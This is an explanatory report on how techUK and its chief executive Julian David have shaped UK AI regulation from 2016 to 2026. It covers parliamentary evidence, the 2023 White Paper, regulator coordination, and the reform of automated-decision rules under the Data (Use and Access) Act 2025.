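# Julian David and techUK on the regulation of AI in the United Kingdom

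## Julian David, techUK and its first positions on AI, 2012 to 2022

Julian David has been chief executive of techUK, the trade association of the United Kingdom's technology industry, since 2012, when it was still called Intellect. As artificial intelligence (AI) grew from a specialist field into a subject for legislation, techUK gave its views on that legislation to successive governments and parliamentary committees. The main choice is whether to leave AI to the regulators that already oversee fields such as medicine, finance and data protection, or to pass one law that covers AI wherever companies use it. techUK has preferred the first option since at least 2016. David's colleagues gave most of techUK's evidence to Parliament, so this report distinguishes techUK's positions from David's own statements.

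David started out in retail and then spent 28 years at IBM in sales and marketing, according to his profile at the University of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. In his last two jobs there he was vice-president for small and medium-sized business in the UK, Ireland, the Netherlands and Africa, and then, for five years, vice-president for the public sector in the UK, Ireland and South Africa. He left in 2009 to work as a consultant, later for small firms trying to establish themselves in local government and health. Intellect made him director general in March 2012. In November 2013 he relaunched it as techUK, with a wider remit and a plan to help create 500,000 jobs by 2020, according to the Computer Weekly interview *TechUK CEO Julian David on 10 years of change in UK IT*. techUK (2026) still named him as chief executive in its press release of 7 July announcing eight new board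 directors.

### How techUK reaches a position

Companies in an industry pay to join a trade association, which represents them collectively to government and provides services such as events and introductions. techUK has around 1,100 members, most of them small or medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). techUK's *Our Team* counts more than 600 SMEs and growing "scale-up" companies, alongside large national and global firms. The board comes from the membership. The directors who joined in July 2026 included executives from Adobe, HP, Deloitte and the London Stock Exchange Group, and the founder of Circularity First.

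Below David, the two people who matter most for AI are Antony Walker and Sue Daley. Walker, the deputy chief executive, oversees policy. Daley, who joined in January 2015, runs the work on technology and innovation and responded publicly to the parliamentary reports on AI of 2016 and 2018.

Members help draft techUK's submissions. In July 2017 techUK's *House of Lords AI Committee Call for Evidence* (2017) told them that a Lords committee wanted submissions, and invited them to contribute to a joint text. Their interests differ. A multinational can afford a compliance department that a firm of ten people cannot, and a business that buys AI tools may welcome legal duties on the seller. A joint text has to be acceptable to all of them, which probably explains why so many of techUK's requests are for clarity, coordination or better-funded regulators. Companies with more specific demands can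 write to Parliament themselves, as Google, IBM and Microsoft did in the inquiries of this period.

In a 2023 interview with Computer Weekly about Brexit, David said techUK's task was to preserve what was good for the technology industry, and added, "We don't have a broader mandate than that." He also rejected the idea that the industry dislikes regulation, saying it likes "regulation that works", applied consistently over time. Few people would disagree with that principle, and it does not show which rules he would accept for AI.

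### Existing regulators or a single AI law

Suppose a company trains software to rank job applicants, using records of the people it hired in the past. If most of them were men, the software will learn to favour men, and each new hire will reinforce the pattern. Mark Gardiner gave this example in evidence to the inquiry behind the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Algorithms in decision-making* (2018). Deleting the applicant's sex from the records may not fix the problem, because software can pick up proxies for it. Louise Amoore of Durham University told the same inquiry that American courtroom algorithms had kept learning proxies for race, such as postcodes, after their makers removed race from the data.

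Under the sector-led approach, which the government and techUK also call "context-specific", existing law applies to this tool. Equality law forbids the discrimination whether a manager or a program causes it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, polices how the company handles applicants' data. A different body, the medicines and medical devices regulator, would oversee a program that reads X-rays, under rules written for medical products.

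A horizontal law is a single statute that covers AI across all sectors. The leading example is the EU AI Act, which classes recruitment software as high-risk. Once the rules for that class apply, the developer will have to manage risks, check the training data, keep technical documentation and provide for human oversight before the product goes on sale. In the sector-led system, by contrast, a rejected applicant typically has to suspect discrimination and then complain.

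Several witnesses argued against horizontal law in the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in the UK* (2018). Chris Reed, a law professor, thought it "inappropriate and impossible" to write one regime for every kind of AI. Jerry Fishenden of the University of Surrey predicted that suppliers would stop calling their products AI. The sector-led approach, however, leaves gaps. Finance and medicine have strong regulators with specialist staff, but recruitment has no equivalent, so job applicants depend on general laws written without machine learning in mind.

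### Evidence to the Lords and Commons, 2016 to 2018

techUK made its early case mostly through select committees. These are small cross-party groups of MPs or peers who investigate a subject and publish recommendations. A committee first issues a call for written evidence, and anyone may answer. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Call for evidence* (2017) set a deadline of 6 September 2017 and a limit of six sides of A4. The committee then invites some people to give oral evidence, in which panels of witnesses answer members' questions and clerks publish the transcript. The government replies to the final report but does not have to accept it.

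The first such exchange on AI came in October 2016, when the Commons Science and Technology Committee reported on robotics and artificial intelligence and advised against regulating the whole field at that point. Daley welcomed this in techUK's *UK must take leadership in AI development and implementation* (2016), saying it echoed techUK's own submission. She pressed the government on skills, saying the country was losing £2 billion a year because employers could not fill specialist digital jobs.

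By June 2017 techUK had turned to how machines might be held to account. The Royal Society and the British Academy, the national academies for science and for the humanities and social sciences, had just proposed a new body to oversee the use of data, after a project whose working group included techUK. techUK's *Why Data Governance Thinking Must Keep Pace to Secure UK’s AI Future* supported the idea, arguing that machine learning raised "issues that go beyond the protection of personal data". techUK asked how anyone could verify that an intelligent machine was safe, find out why it had failed, or challenge its decisions. It answered that healthcare, finance and the car industry already required a high level of human control and transparency, and that their good practice should spread.

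The evidence techUK gave to the Lords inquiry, due less than three months later, had a narrower focus. In the passages that the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence quoted, techUK attributed the concerns about AI to the way systems use data. It called the existing data protection framework "already sufficient" and expected the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018, to strengthen it further. It said any other concerns should be "fully identified, understood and discussed" before anyone decided whether to legislate. This focus on data fits poorly with the June article, because driverless cars were one of techUK's own examples and data protection law does not govern whether they brake in time.

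The committee's conclusion in April 2018 was close to what techUK wanted. "Blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate," it wrote, and existing regulators were best placed to judge what their sectors needed. It is hard to say how much techUK influenced this, because the Alan Turing Institute, the Law Society and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group that does not represent industry, had made similar arguments. But the campaign group Big Brother Watch asked for an independent supervisory body, and the law firm Bristows argued that strict rules can win public trust for a new technology, as they had in aviation. The committee noted that few witnesses had told it clearly which specific regulation to consider, which must have helped those who advised waiting.

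techUK had another route to the committee. On 7 December 2017 it hosted five of the peers at a roundtable for small and medium-sized businesses, although Accenture, Cisco, Google, IBM, Oracle and Vodafone also sent people. Much of the talk was about money for growing companies, the shortage of AI developers and immigration rules. On ethics, many of those present wanted a code of practice and clearer guidance on the GDPR. The group also thought that developers would need to design explainability into their systems from the start, and that tracing liability would require new mechanisms. None of this was techUK policy. It does suggest that companies in the room saw problems which data protection law would not settle by itself.

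Daley warmly welcomed the Lords report in a response issued by techUK (2018). She particularly praised its call to coordinate and consolidate the many existing ethical codes, so that businesses "looking to do the right thing" could follow them. She also approved of the committee's five principles for an AI code, which included intelligibility, fairness and a ban on giving machines autonomous power to hurt or deceive people. She said ethics would work alongside regulation, including the new data protection rules.

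techUK made more specific proposals to the Commons inquiry into algorithms, which reported in May 2018. It gave only written evidence; the businesses that gave oral evidence were Google, Microsoft, Twitter, Experian and DeepMind. techUK described audit as key to trust in algorithms and asked the government to bring more diversity into the AI profession. It also proposed a "UK Algorithmic Transparency Challenge" to encourage companies and universities to invent ways of making algorithms easier to understand. Its one clear objection was to ethics boards, which examine the moral questions an algorithm raises. It said these "could be seen as a burden" for the small firms with most to gain from automated decisions.

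The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee wanted more than this. It thought that ethics boards, codes, audits and certification should all play a part, and called such measures urgent. Where an algorithm affects people's rights and liberties, it wanted the government to ensure by default that explanations of how the algorithm works are published. It also found a weakness in the law on which techUK had relied. The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a recruiter glances at the software's ranking and approves it, a human has taken part, so the protection may not apply even though the software in effect made the choice. European data protection authorities had advised that only meaningful human input should count. The committee still thought the law was unclear, and pointed out that people cannot opt out of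 an automated decision they do not know about.

In her reply for techUK, Daley accepted that bias, transparency and accountability were problems "that must be addressed", and did not mention ethics boards again. She asked for more resources for the ICO. The request follows from the sector-led approach, which requires existing regulators to supervise AI on top of their other work. The Lords committee was also worried about the extra work and recommended taking the National Audit Office's advice on whether regulators could handle it.

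### New institutions and the ethics summits

In May 2018 Daley also asked for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to be set up quickly. The government had announced it the previous November, and the minister responsible, Matt Hancock, told the Lords inquiry that it would develop an ethical framework, recommend changes to policy and promote standards for the use of data. techUK saw it as much the kind of institution that the two academies had proposed in 2017. Daley saw its role as "deepening understanding and developing policy", which is an adviser's work. The Lords committee noted that ministers planned to establish the Centre in law and had compared it to the fertility regulator. It warned them against creating an AI regulator by accident, but added that the plans could serve as a blueprint if Britain ever needed one.

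techUK also built a forum of its own. It held the first of its annual digital ethics summits in December 2017, with Elizabeth Denham, then Information Commissioner, among the speakers. techUK's *Digital Ethics Summit 2026* recalls that the first meeting asked what institutions and skills the country needed to keep the technology "a force for good". It goes on to list bodies that techUK called for and that now exist: the Ada Lovelace Institute, which does independent research, the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, and the AI Assurance Consortium. The list comes from publicity for an event and gives no dates for the calls, so it is thin evidence of influence. It is a better guide to techUK's preferences, since none of the three can fine a company or take a product off the market. The same page concedes that other bodies have since closed and may have left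 gaps.

David explained the interest in ethics partly with an anecdote. He told Computer Weekly that a colleague had once watched two Cambridge academics show what they could do with data scraped from Facebook, and had asked them whether it was ethical. David said the work became Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy at the centre of a scandal over the personal data of some 87 million Facebook users. He concluded that the industry itself had to deal with such questions, because people who do not trust technology companies will not let them use health data for research, for instance.

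### The National AI Strategy and the 2022 paper

In September 2021 the government published its National AI Strategy, which promised a system of governance that would support researchers and entrepreneurs while keeping the confidence of consumers and citizens. The strategy also announced a white paper, a formal statement of policy, to set out the details. techUK tried to shape the white paper in advance. Its short position paper *Governance for an AI future*, published on 15 March 2022, made four recommendations.

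The first was to sort AI systems into tiers by risk, using clear criteria, and to match the requirements to the tier. A program that ranks job applicants would presumably face more demands than one that filters spam. Second, techUK asked the government to consider the whole life of a system, from planning and procurement to daily use, and to make clear at which stage people can reasonably be expected to deal with each risk. This matters for the hiring program because the developer controls the design, while the employer supplies the applicants and acts on the results.

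The third recommendation concerned AI assurance, the testing, audit and certification that show whether a system does what its maker claims. techUK wanted the government to encourage and oversee a market in these services and to work with industry on consistent requirements for them. Some companies close to techUK stood to gain from such a market, including BSI Group, which sells certification and had attended the 2017 roundtable. The proposal could still be a good one, but government oversight would be important because a developer that pays for its own audit will be tempted to choose a lenient auditor.

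Finally, techUK asked that new rules neither duplicate nor contradict existing regulation. This was a milder form of the argument it had made to the Lords in 2017, that data law was sufficient and the case for anything more had yet to be made. By 2022 it accepted that a governance regime was coming and concentrated on keeping it proportionate.

The call for tiers also brought techUK closer to the European model than its earlier statements had, because the European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 was based on levels of risk. For "high risk" to mean the same thing in a bank, a hospital and a recruitment agency, someone has to write the criteria for all three, and having separate regulators does not by itself ensure that anyone will. The government gave its answer a year later, in the AI White Paper of March 2023.

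## The 2023 AI White Paper and techUK's evidence to Parliament

The government published its AI White Paper, "A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation", on 29 March 2023. Ministers chose the sector-led approach, in which existing regulators would apply five common principles to AI in their own fields and a central team would coordinate them. techUK supported the plan, but with conditions. Some would cost the government money, and at least one would probably need the kind of legislation that ministers hoped to avoid.

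### How the White Paper was meant to work

The five principles cover safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress. An AI system should be secure and reliable, and people should be able to learn as much about how it works as its use requires. It should treat people fairly, and someone should be responsible for it. Anyone it harms should be able to challenge its decisions and obtain a remedy. Ministers planned to issue the principles and some initial guidance to regulators within six months, according to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023). Each regulator would then publish its own guidance on applying the principles in its field. For example, the ICO might explain how employers should check hiring software for fairness, and the medicines regulator might explain the safety requirements for software that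 reads X-rays.

The government wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology, because the same system can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. For example, Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute said in the Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023) that a large language model, the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT, poses different risks when it writes poetry than when it recommends medical treatment.

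Ministers proposed no new statute at first, so regulators would apply the principles using their existing powers. The government expected later, "when parliamentary time allows", to give them a legal duty to have due regard to the principles. This would require regulators to consider the principles but leave the decisions to them. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the Lords committee that some regulators privately doubted the duty would affect their decisions.

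The principles also differed in legal force, as David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute explained in Big Innovation Centre's *Feedback on the AI White Paper* (2023), the record of a meeting of MPs and peers that June. Fairness already had a legal basis in the Equality Act and the Human Rights Act, but transparency, accountability and redress had no comparable one. A regulator might therefore find that a company had ignored the transparency principle but have no rule to enforce.

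The central function had six tasks. It would:

- check whether the whole framework was working
- assess AI risks across the economy
- look ahead for new developments and gaps
- support testbeds and "sandboxes", in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision
- inform businesses and the public
- keep British rules compatible with those abroad

The work would start inside government, and ministers would decide later whether to hand it to an independent body. They did not promise a first version for at least a year.

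In techUK's first reaction, *UK Government unveils its approach to regulating AI with White Paper* (2023), Sue Daley welcomed the "context-specific, principle-based approach" and said the government must now prioritise regulators' capacity, expertise and coordination. The consultation drew 409 responses, according to the UK government's *AI regulation* (2023), and techUK sent one.

### Holden's conditions

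techUK had given its fullest account of these conditions two months before the White Paper came out. Ministers had sketched their approach in July 2022, and techUK (2022) answered that paper in September. It also sent written evidence to the Commons inquiry into the governance of AI. On 25 January 2023 Katherine Holden, then its head of data analytics, AI and digital identity, appeared at the inquiry's first public hearing, which the Science and Technology Committee's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) records. Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked her what the White Paper should contain.

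Holden began by saying that regulators would need time and staff to find the riskiest applications. Manish Patel, whose company Jiva.ai makes AI tools for healthcare, had just told the committee about a program that seemed to detect breast cancer in scans with great accuracy. When its developers examined how it worked, they found that it relied on the diagnosis printed in a corner of the image. A regulator without the staff to question such results could approve a useless product. Patel thought the medicines regulator had the expertise but too few people.

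She also wanted formal structures to coordinate regulators. Her model was an expanded Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which the ICO, the communications regulator Ofcom, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Competition and Markets Authority already worked together. She asked for government to encourage and oversee a market in AI assurance, as techUK had proposed in 2022, and for British rules to be compatible with other countries' rules.

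Earlier in the hearing Holden had called for a map of the existing rules. She said small companies faced many overlapping guidelines and standards and could not easily tell which applied to them. The map would show the overlaps and, more importantly, the gaps. Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative MP, asked whether one department or regulator should then take charge of all AI governance. Holden preferred the mixed system "as long as things do not fall through the cracks", and suggested that a body such as the government's Office for AI might bring the right regulators together.

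None of these requests would have put a new legal duty on techUK's members, although better-staffed regulators might enforce existing duties more often. The requests also addressed real needs, because a government that relies on dozens of regulators has to pay for their expertise and decide who handles a case that none of them clearly covers.

### Live facial recognition

Holden's test case was live facial recognition. Cameras scan faces in a public place, software compares them with a list of wanted people, and an officer decides what to do about a match. Under her scheme, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, the ICO, the Home Office and any other affected regulators would form a small working group. They would compare their existing rules and identify gaps, and one of them might take the lead on filling those gaps.

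She thought a full ban, which she associated with Europe, could stifle innovation. She said the technology might find missing children or help identify mental illness. But she wanted a public conversation about where the police could and could not use it.

Butler told Holden that she sounded "quite excited" about a technology that Butler found frightening. She raised the case of Randall Reid, who spent almost a week in jail over a robbery he had been nowhere near, and asked whether regulation could remove bias from facial recognition. Holden replied that developers could reduce bias but that some was innate in training data. She accepted that "we cannot have the technology being used in that kind of way", and said future rules might limit it to narrow uses. Earlier that morning, Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor whose company worked with the Scottish police on processing case reports,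 had called the police use of AI that Butler described "a no-go area".

In a case like Reid's, the ICO could ask whether the police had handled his image lawfully, and a court could consider discrimination. Neither would settle whether officers should be allowed to arrest someone mainly because of a computer match. That is a question about policing, which is the responsibility of the Home Office, and the Home Office would sit in Holden's working group. The group could discover that nobody has made a rule on this, but it could make one only if a member had the power and the will to do so. Holden argued for her approach mainly on the grounds of speed, because the government could convene the regulators and "start tomorrow" without passing a new law. That is a real advantage for producing guidance, but a much smaller one where the gap is in the law.

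### The 10% claim

Holden opened her evidence by saying that AI could raise UK GDP by 10% by the end of 2030. Aaron Bell, a Conservative MP, was doubtful. He calculated that this meant about one percentage point of extra growth a year for eight years, when the UK had long struggled to grow by much more than 1.5% a year. He asked where the figure came from and how much growth AI had produced so far.

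Holden said the figure came from research done for the government, but she did not name the research, and she said she had no figure for growth to date. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked her to answer both questions in writing, and she agreed. The committee's August 2023 report lists only one written submission from techUK. That submission is numbered just before a paper the committee was already discussing in January, so it almost certainly predates the hearing. Holden may have replied by letter, which committees publish separately, but the source of the 10% figure remains untraced.

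Her practical examples were more modest. During the pandemic, an algorithm at the online grocer Ocado, a techUK member, recommended suspending sales of bottled water. This freed enough room in Ocado's vans to serve 6,000 more customers a week. She said about 30% of finance and legal businesses had adopted some form of AI, compared with 12% in retail and hospitality. These figures suggest room for growth, but they cannot support an estimate for the whole economy.

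### Foundation models and the missing regulators

By the summer of 2023, ChatGPT had changed the debate. It runs on a foundation model, a large general-purpose system that other companies can adapt for many products. Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive, told the June meeting of MPs and peers that relying on several regulators was still the right approach to most AI risks. But he conceded that "the White Paper is behind the debate already" on whether foundation models needed stricter central rules.

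Walker listed five things the government could do quickly. It should separate immediate risks such as deepfakes from long-term and hypothetical ones, fund the regulators and the central function, and settle the roles of the various AI bodies. It should also help regulators turn the principles into practice, and bring academics and civil society into the summit planned for that autumn. In *Five urgent actions needed on AI by UK Government*, techUK offered to help create a forum where regulators could learn from specialists in AI ethics.

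Holden returned to Parliament on 17 October 2023 for the Lords inquiry into large language models. She told peers that the UK had more than 95 regulators, some of which had not yet thought about AI. They could not each define "high risk" in their own way, so she asked for the central function to write common criteria, which techUK's 2022 tiers of risk had lacked.

Holden also wanted the central function to be independent of ministers and to report almost directly to Parliament, so that an election or a reshuffle would not interrupt its work. In its consultation response, techUK had asked for staff with experience of auditing, law, security, ethics and the practical use of AI, and Holden suggested recruiting them through secondments. Ostmann said regulators had told his institute that they too favoured independence. But Holden acknowledged that putting the function on a statutory footing would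 take more money and parliamentary time. In January she had praised the government's approach because it did not have to wait for Parliament.

Birtwistle agreed that regulating AI close to its use had many advantages, but objected that most regulators have no power over the company that builds a foundation model. If a developer's model is used in a medical device, a bank's chatbot and a recruitment tool, the medicines regulator can require the developer to prevent discrimination in the device, but cannot order the same change for the other two. The Financial Conduct Authority's powers usually cover the bank rather than its supplier, as Ostmann explained, and the bank may not be able to find out how the model works. The ICO and the competition authority can act across sectors, but only on issues within their remits.

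Birtwistle also pointed to fields with no regulator of their own, including recruitment and parts of central government such as benefits and tax administration. Fran Bennett, the Ada Lovelace Institute's interim director, had raised the same problem in June about AI in job interviews.

Holden thought many regulators already had enough powers over large language models, and pointed to the ICO's preliminary enforcement notice against Snap over its chatbot. She wanted an in-depth review of what was new about the risks, and whether existing rules covered them, before regulators were given more powers. Pressed by Baroness Harding, Holden said the review should probably happen centrally. Asked about developers, she said the central function could look along the whole supply chain and establish which regulator was responsible, and that better assurance would help locate the fault.

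This works when a responsible regulator exists, as the Snap case shows for data protection. It does not help a job applicant whose problem no regulator is responsible for, and assurance cannot compel a developer abroad to hand over its documents. A review before new powers was sensible in principle, since Parliament could otherwise have duplicated rules that already worked, but it also delayed any new powers. Birtwistle warned that companies were already building these models into search engines and office software, and that regulation becomes harder once people depend on a product.

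### The committee's reports and the government's reply

The Commons committee, by then renamed the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, published its interim report on 31 August 2023. The committee called the sectoral approach "a sensible starting point", partly because new regulators take time to set up, and cited Holden's idea of an expanded DRCF. But it thought the White Paper risked falling behind the technology. It recommended a gap analysis covering regulators' powers as well as their resources, and a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the next King's Speech. techUK had asked for much of the gap analysis but not for the Bill.

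The government responded to the White Paper consultation on 6 February 2024 and proposed no immediate legislation. The government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership* announced £10 million to help regulators develop skills and tools, and asked key regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April. Each plan was to cover the risks in the regulator's field, its current expertise and its work for the year ahead. Ministers also set out early thinking on binding duties for developers of the most advanced models.

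Birtwistle had told the Lords committee that the regulators people trust to keep planes and medicines safe cost tens of millions of pounds a year, and Holden had agreed that this was roughly the right scale. By comparison, the £10 million comes to about £700,000 each if divided equally among the nearly 15 regulators that had to publish plans. IAPP's *With whitepaper response UK takes more hands off AI approach* reports that Birtwistle called the government's approach "all eyes, no hands" because both the funding and the regulators' powers fell short.

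In the government's press release, David welcomed the "pro-innovation and pro-safety approach" and asked ministers to move quickly, above all by delivering the funding and "getting the Central Function up and running". He also wanted them to bring more expertise into government, assess the immediate risks and start "identifying the gaps in our regulatory system". If they did, he thought the White Paper could give companies the clarity they needed to adopt AI.

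David's statement repeated several of Holden's conditions but did not mention a common definition of high risk or the independence of the central function, which the government was setting up internally. These omissions do not prove that he had dropped either request, since a complaint would be unlikely in a supportive quotation in a government press release, beside others from Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Amazon. techUK's longer analysis, *UK Government puts forward plans to regulate AI*, pressed for details of how regulators would share the money but did not raise independence either.

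Most of the regulators then published their plans, which techUK called a welcome first step. But it said that the energy regulator Ofgem had offered only a "light update" and that the product safety regulator had yet to publish. It thought this hinted at the risks of poor coordination.

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), on 28 May, shortly before a general election. The committee still thought the sectoral approach was right, but said the next government should be ready to legislate if regulators turned out to lack the powers to protect the public, as Computer Weekly reported in *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. The committee thus left techUK's preferred system in place while accepting that Birtwistle's objection might yet prove decisive.

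### The 2025 report and the conditions in 2026

The Labour government elected in July 2024 judged regulation by its effect on growth. In January 2025 it endorsed an action plan by the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford, who recommended a more centralised system if sector regulators did not do enough to promote innovation, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK AI action plan provides for shift in regulatory approach*. The committee, by contrast, had considered new law in order to protect the public.

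techUK published its own proposals on 21 May 2025. They covered digital regulation in general, with AI as one of several sectors. techUK's *Evolving Digital Regulation for Growth and Innovation* (2025) cited a poll of 250 senior people in the industry, who ranked the regulatory burden among the biggest barriers to growth. The ten recommendations, which BusinessCloud listed in full, were:

1. Government should explain what supporting growth means for different regulators.
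2. Regulators should publish growth commitments that can be measured.
3. Government should strengthen reviews of rules already in force, including their cumulative cost.
4. The new Regulatory Innovation Office should map existing rules to find where more sandboxes are needed, and coordinate existing schemes.
5. Small firms should get targeted help with regulation.
6. Regulators should set goals and work flexibly with industry to reach them, a model called Outcome Based Cooperative Regulation.
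7. Regulators should have more varied boards and well-resourced teams for dealing with business.
8. A shared calendar should show digital regulators' plans for the next 24 months.
9. Investigations should be faster, more predictable and more transparent.
10. New rules should follow international standards where appropriate.

David said of the report that "pro-growth regulation isn't about deregulation; it's about doing regulation differently." Its recommendations mostly support this, since none calls for repealing a particular protection, and clearer procedures would help small companies. But techUK also welcomed the government's plan to cut the administrative cost of regulation by a quarter, and reviews of cumulative cost could well lead to fewer rules. The emphasis had also changed since 2023, when Holden wanted regulators to have the capacity to identify high-risk AI. The 2025 recommendation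 on resources was mainly about regulators' dealings with industry, and a regulator that has to publish measurable growth commitments may give less weight to harms that are harder to measure.

According to techUK's *HMT Regulation Action Plan*, the government committed in October 2025 to most of the ten recommendations. techUK also said that the AI Growth Lab, a government initiative, reflected its advice on sandboxes. Both claims about techUK's influence are its own, and the government's commitments do not show that it completed the reforms.

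By 2026 progress on the 2023 conditions had been uneven, with AI assurance probably furthest along. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reported in June 2026 that investors were asking for assurance evidence and that insurers were taking it into account. techUK was to lead the industry advisory group of the government's AI assurance consortium, so it is well informed on the subject but hardly neutral.

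Coordination between regulators had improved but was not secure. The DRCF had run a pilot service that gave free informal advice to innovators whose products fell within the remit of at least two of its members. Kate Jones, the forum's chief executive, said at the launch of the 2025 report that all the members wanted a next phase but were still considering how to fund it (*techUK pro-growth regulation report launch*, 2025). According to the DRCF's *What the UK Told Us About AI Adoption and Digital Regulation*, the forum has since opened a Thematic Innovation Hub and begun work on a single library of its members' rules. The library would supply part of the map that Holden wanted. techUK was still asking for a mapping exercise in 2025, so its earlier request had evidently not been fully met.

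Regulators had received some money, though far less than the scale Holden accepted in October 2023. The government had set up the central function, but under ministers. Neither the February 2024 announcement nor techUK's analysis of it mentioned a common definition of high risk. Compatibility with other countries' rules was still on techUK's list in 2025. For companies that sell across the Channel, that depended heavily on how far British law would diverge from the EU's.

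## Data protection reform and divergence from the EU AI Act

In July 2023 MPs asked techUK how far British technology law should depart from the EU's. Neil Ross, its associate director for policy, said techUK wanted "divergence for advantage", most obviously in data and AI, and "convergence for convenience" where common rules help trade. In the European Scrutiny Committee's *Regulating after Brexit* (2023), his example of convergence was CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. Britain and the EU already set high standards for electronic goods, and a shared mark lets companies sell the same product across Europe.

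Data and AI are harder to divide up in this way. If the UK loosens its data protection law too far, the EU can stop personal data from flowing freely to the UK. A British company that sells AI in the EU has to follow the EU's AI rules whatever the UK Parliament decides.

### Article 22 and a refused loan

Until February 2026, Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the version of the EU law that Britain kept after Brexit, protected people against solely automated decisions. It covered cases such as a bank's software refusing someone a loan without any employee looking at the application. MPs had found this protection unclear in 2018. It applied only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, as the text in Fieldfisher's *Automated individual decision making, including profiling* shows.

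The bank could still automate the refusal, but only if automation was necessary for entering into the loan contract, a domestic law authorised it, or the applicant gave explicit consent. If the bank relied on the contract or on consent, the applicant could explain their side, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene.

These rights were difficult to use. Michael Birtwistle told the European Scrutiny Committee that a borrower might see only a generic privacy notice and be unable to find out how the bank had reached its decision. Businesses complained that the law was unclear, and the government agreed.

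### The Bill that fell in 2024

Ross told the committee that ministers had originally asked whether to remove the right to have a person review an automated decision. The industry advised against it. Without redress, he said, people would lose faith in these systems and stop using them, leaving techUK's members with fewer customers.

The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which the government first introduced in July 2022, kept the right. In techUK's *One final push needed to reap the full benefits of reform*, the association cited this as evidence that the Bill struck a good balance. Ministers paused the Bill that September and brought back a revised version on 8 March 2023. It would have:

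- given organisations more freedom to automate significant decisions, with safeguards
- limited the duty to keep processing records to organisations whose work was likely to pose high risks to people
- confirmed that commercial research could use the GDPR's special provisions for science
- created a list of "recognised" legitimate interests, such as preventing crime, for which an organisation could use personal data without first weighing its own interests against the individual's.

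The UK government's *British Businesses to Save Billions Under New UK Version of GDPR* put the savings at £4.7 billion over ten years. In the same press release, David welcomed a "targeted package of reforms" that he said would give companies "greater legal confidence" to conduct research, deliver basic services and develop technologies such as AI. He also expected it to keep standards of protection high and preserve "data adequacy with the EU", but he did not mention automated decisions.

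techUK's briefing for MPs and peers, techUK's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill*, was more critical. It supported the list of recognised interests, because a bank trying to stop a fraud should not have to complete a long legal assessment first. But it wanted the government to clarify what would happen when software made a significant decision for one of the listed purposes. A bank might, for example, automatically block a customer it suspected of fraud. techUK said people needed confidence that someone had carried out "a rigorous balancing test", and a clear route to redress. It also asked for explicit rules on using personal data to detect and correct bias in AI systems.

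Birtwistle's objection was broader. He told the committee that the Bill weakened the safeguards in the UK GDPR, which mattered more now that AI products had become widely available over the previous six months. He was worried about Article 22 and also about the duties that apply before anything goes wrong, such as keeping records and assessing whether a use of data might cause harm. Ross said the Bill preserved citizens' core rights and changed only how companies delivered them. This was largely true of the right to a review, but it was a weaker answer on records and assessments, because a person who challenges a decision needs evidence of how the organisation made it.

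The committee's chair, Sir William Cash, mistakenly told the witnesses that the Bill had already received Royal Assent. Ross later suggested that Cash had been referring to the Financial Services and Markets Bill. According to the House of Commons Library, the data Bill reached the Lords only on 6 December 2023, and according to the Senedd's *Legislative Consent* page, it failed to pass before Parliament closed on 24 May 2024 for the general election. In *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill falls* (2024), techUK blamed the failure on a dispute in the Lords over late amendments from the Department for Work and Pensions on data sharing.

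### What the 2025 Act changed

The Labour government revived much of the reform in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025. Section 80 of the Act replaced Article 22. The new rules apply to decisions made from 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

| | Article 22 | The 2025 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Can the bank leave the decision to software? | Only if the contract requires it, a law authorises it or the applicant explicitly consents | Yes, with tighter limits if it uses sensitive data such as health records |
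| Can the applicant contest it and get human intervention? | Yes | Yes |
| When is a decision "solely" automated? | The article gave no definition | When no human has any meaningful involvement |

The bank must also give the applicant information about the decision and let them make representations. The applicant keeps the main remedy, and the new definition should make it harder for a bank to escape the rules by having an employee approve every result without reading it. But the bank no longer has to justify using software alone. Erskine-Fox, a lawyer, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An applicant who does not know about the right to a review, or does not have time to pursue it, will never have a person consider the application.

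techUK presented it as a smaller change. In techUK's *Data (Use and Access) Bill*, its briefing before the Act passed, it said organisations would be able to automate more "low-risk" decisions. Its examples were personalising a service, speeding up a login and estimating whether a credit application would succeed. Mortgage reviews and employment decisions would have clear safeguards.

This describes section 80 poorly. Article 22 covered only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so it never stopped a company from automating a login. Section 80 mostly gives companies new freedom to automate significant decisions. techUK has a better argument about borderline cases, where cautious companies may have avoided automation because they could not tell whether a decision was significant. Its credit example is borderline because an estimate that helps people compare lenders does little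 harm, but one that dissuades someone from applying may affect them almost as much as a refusal.

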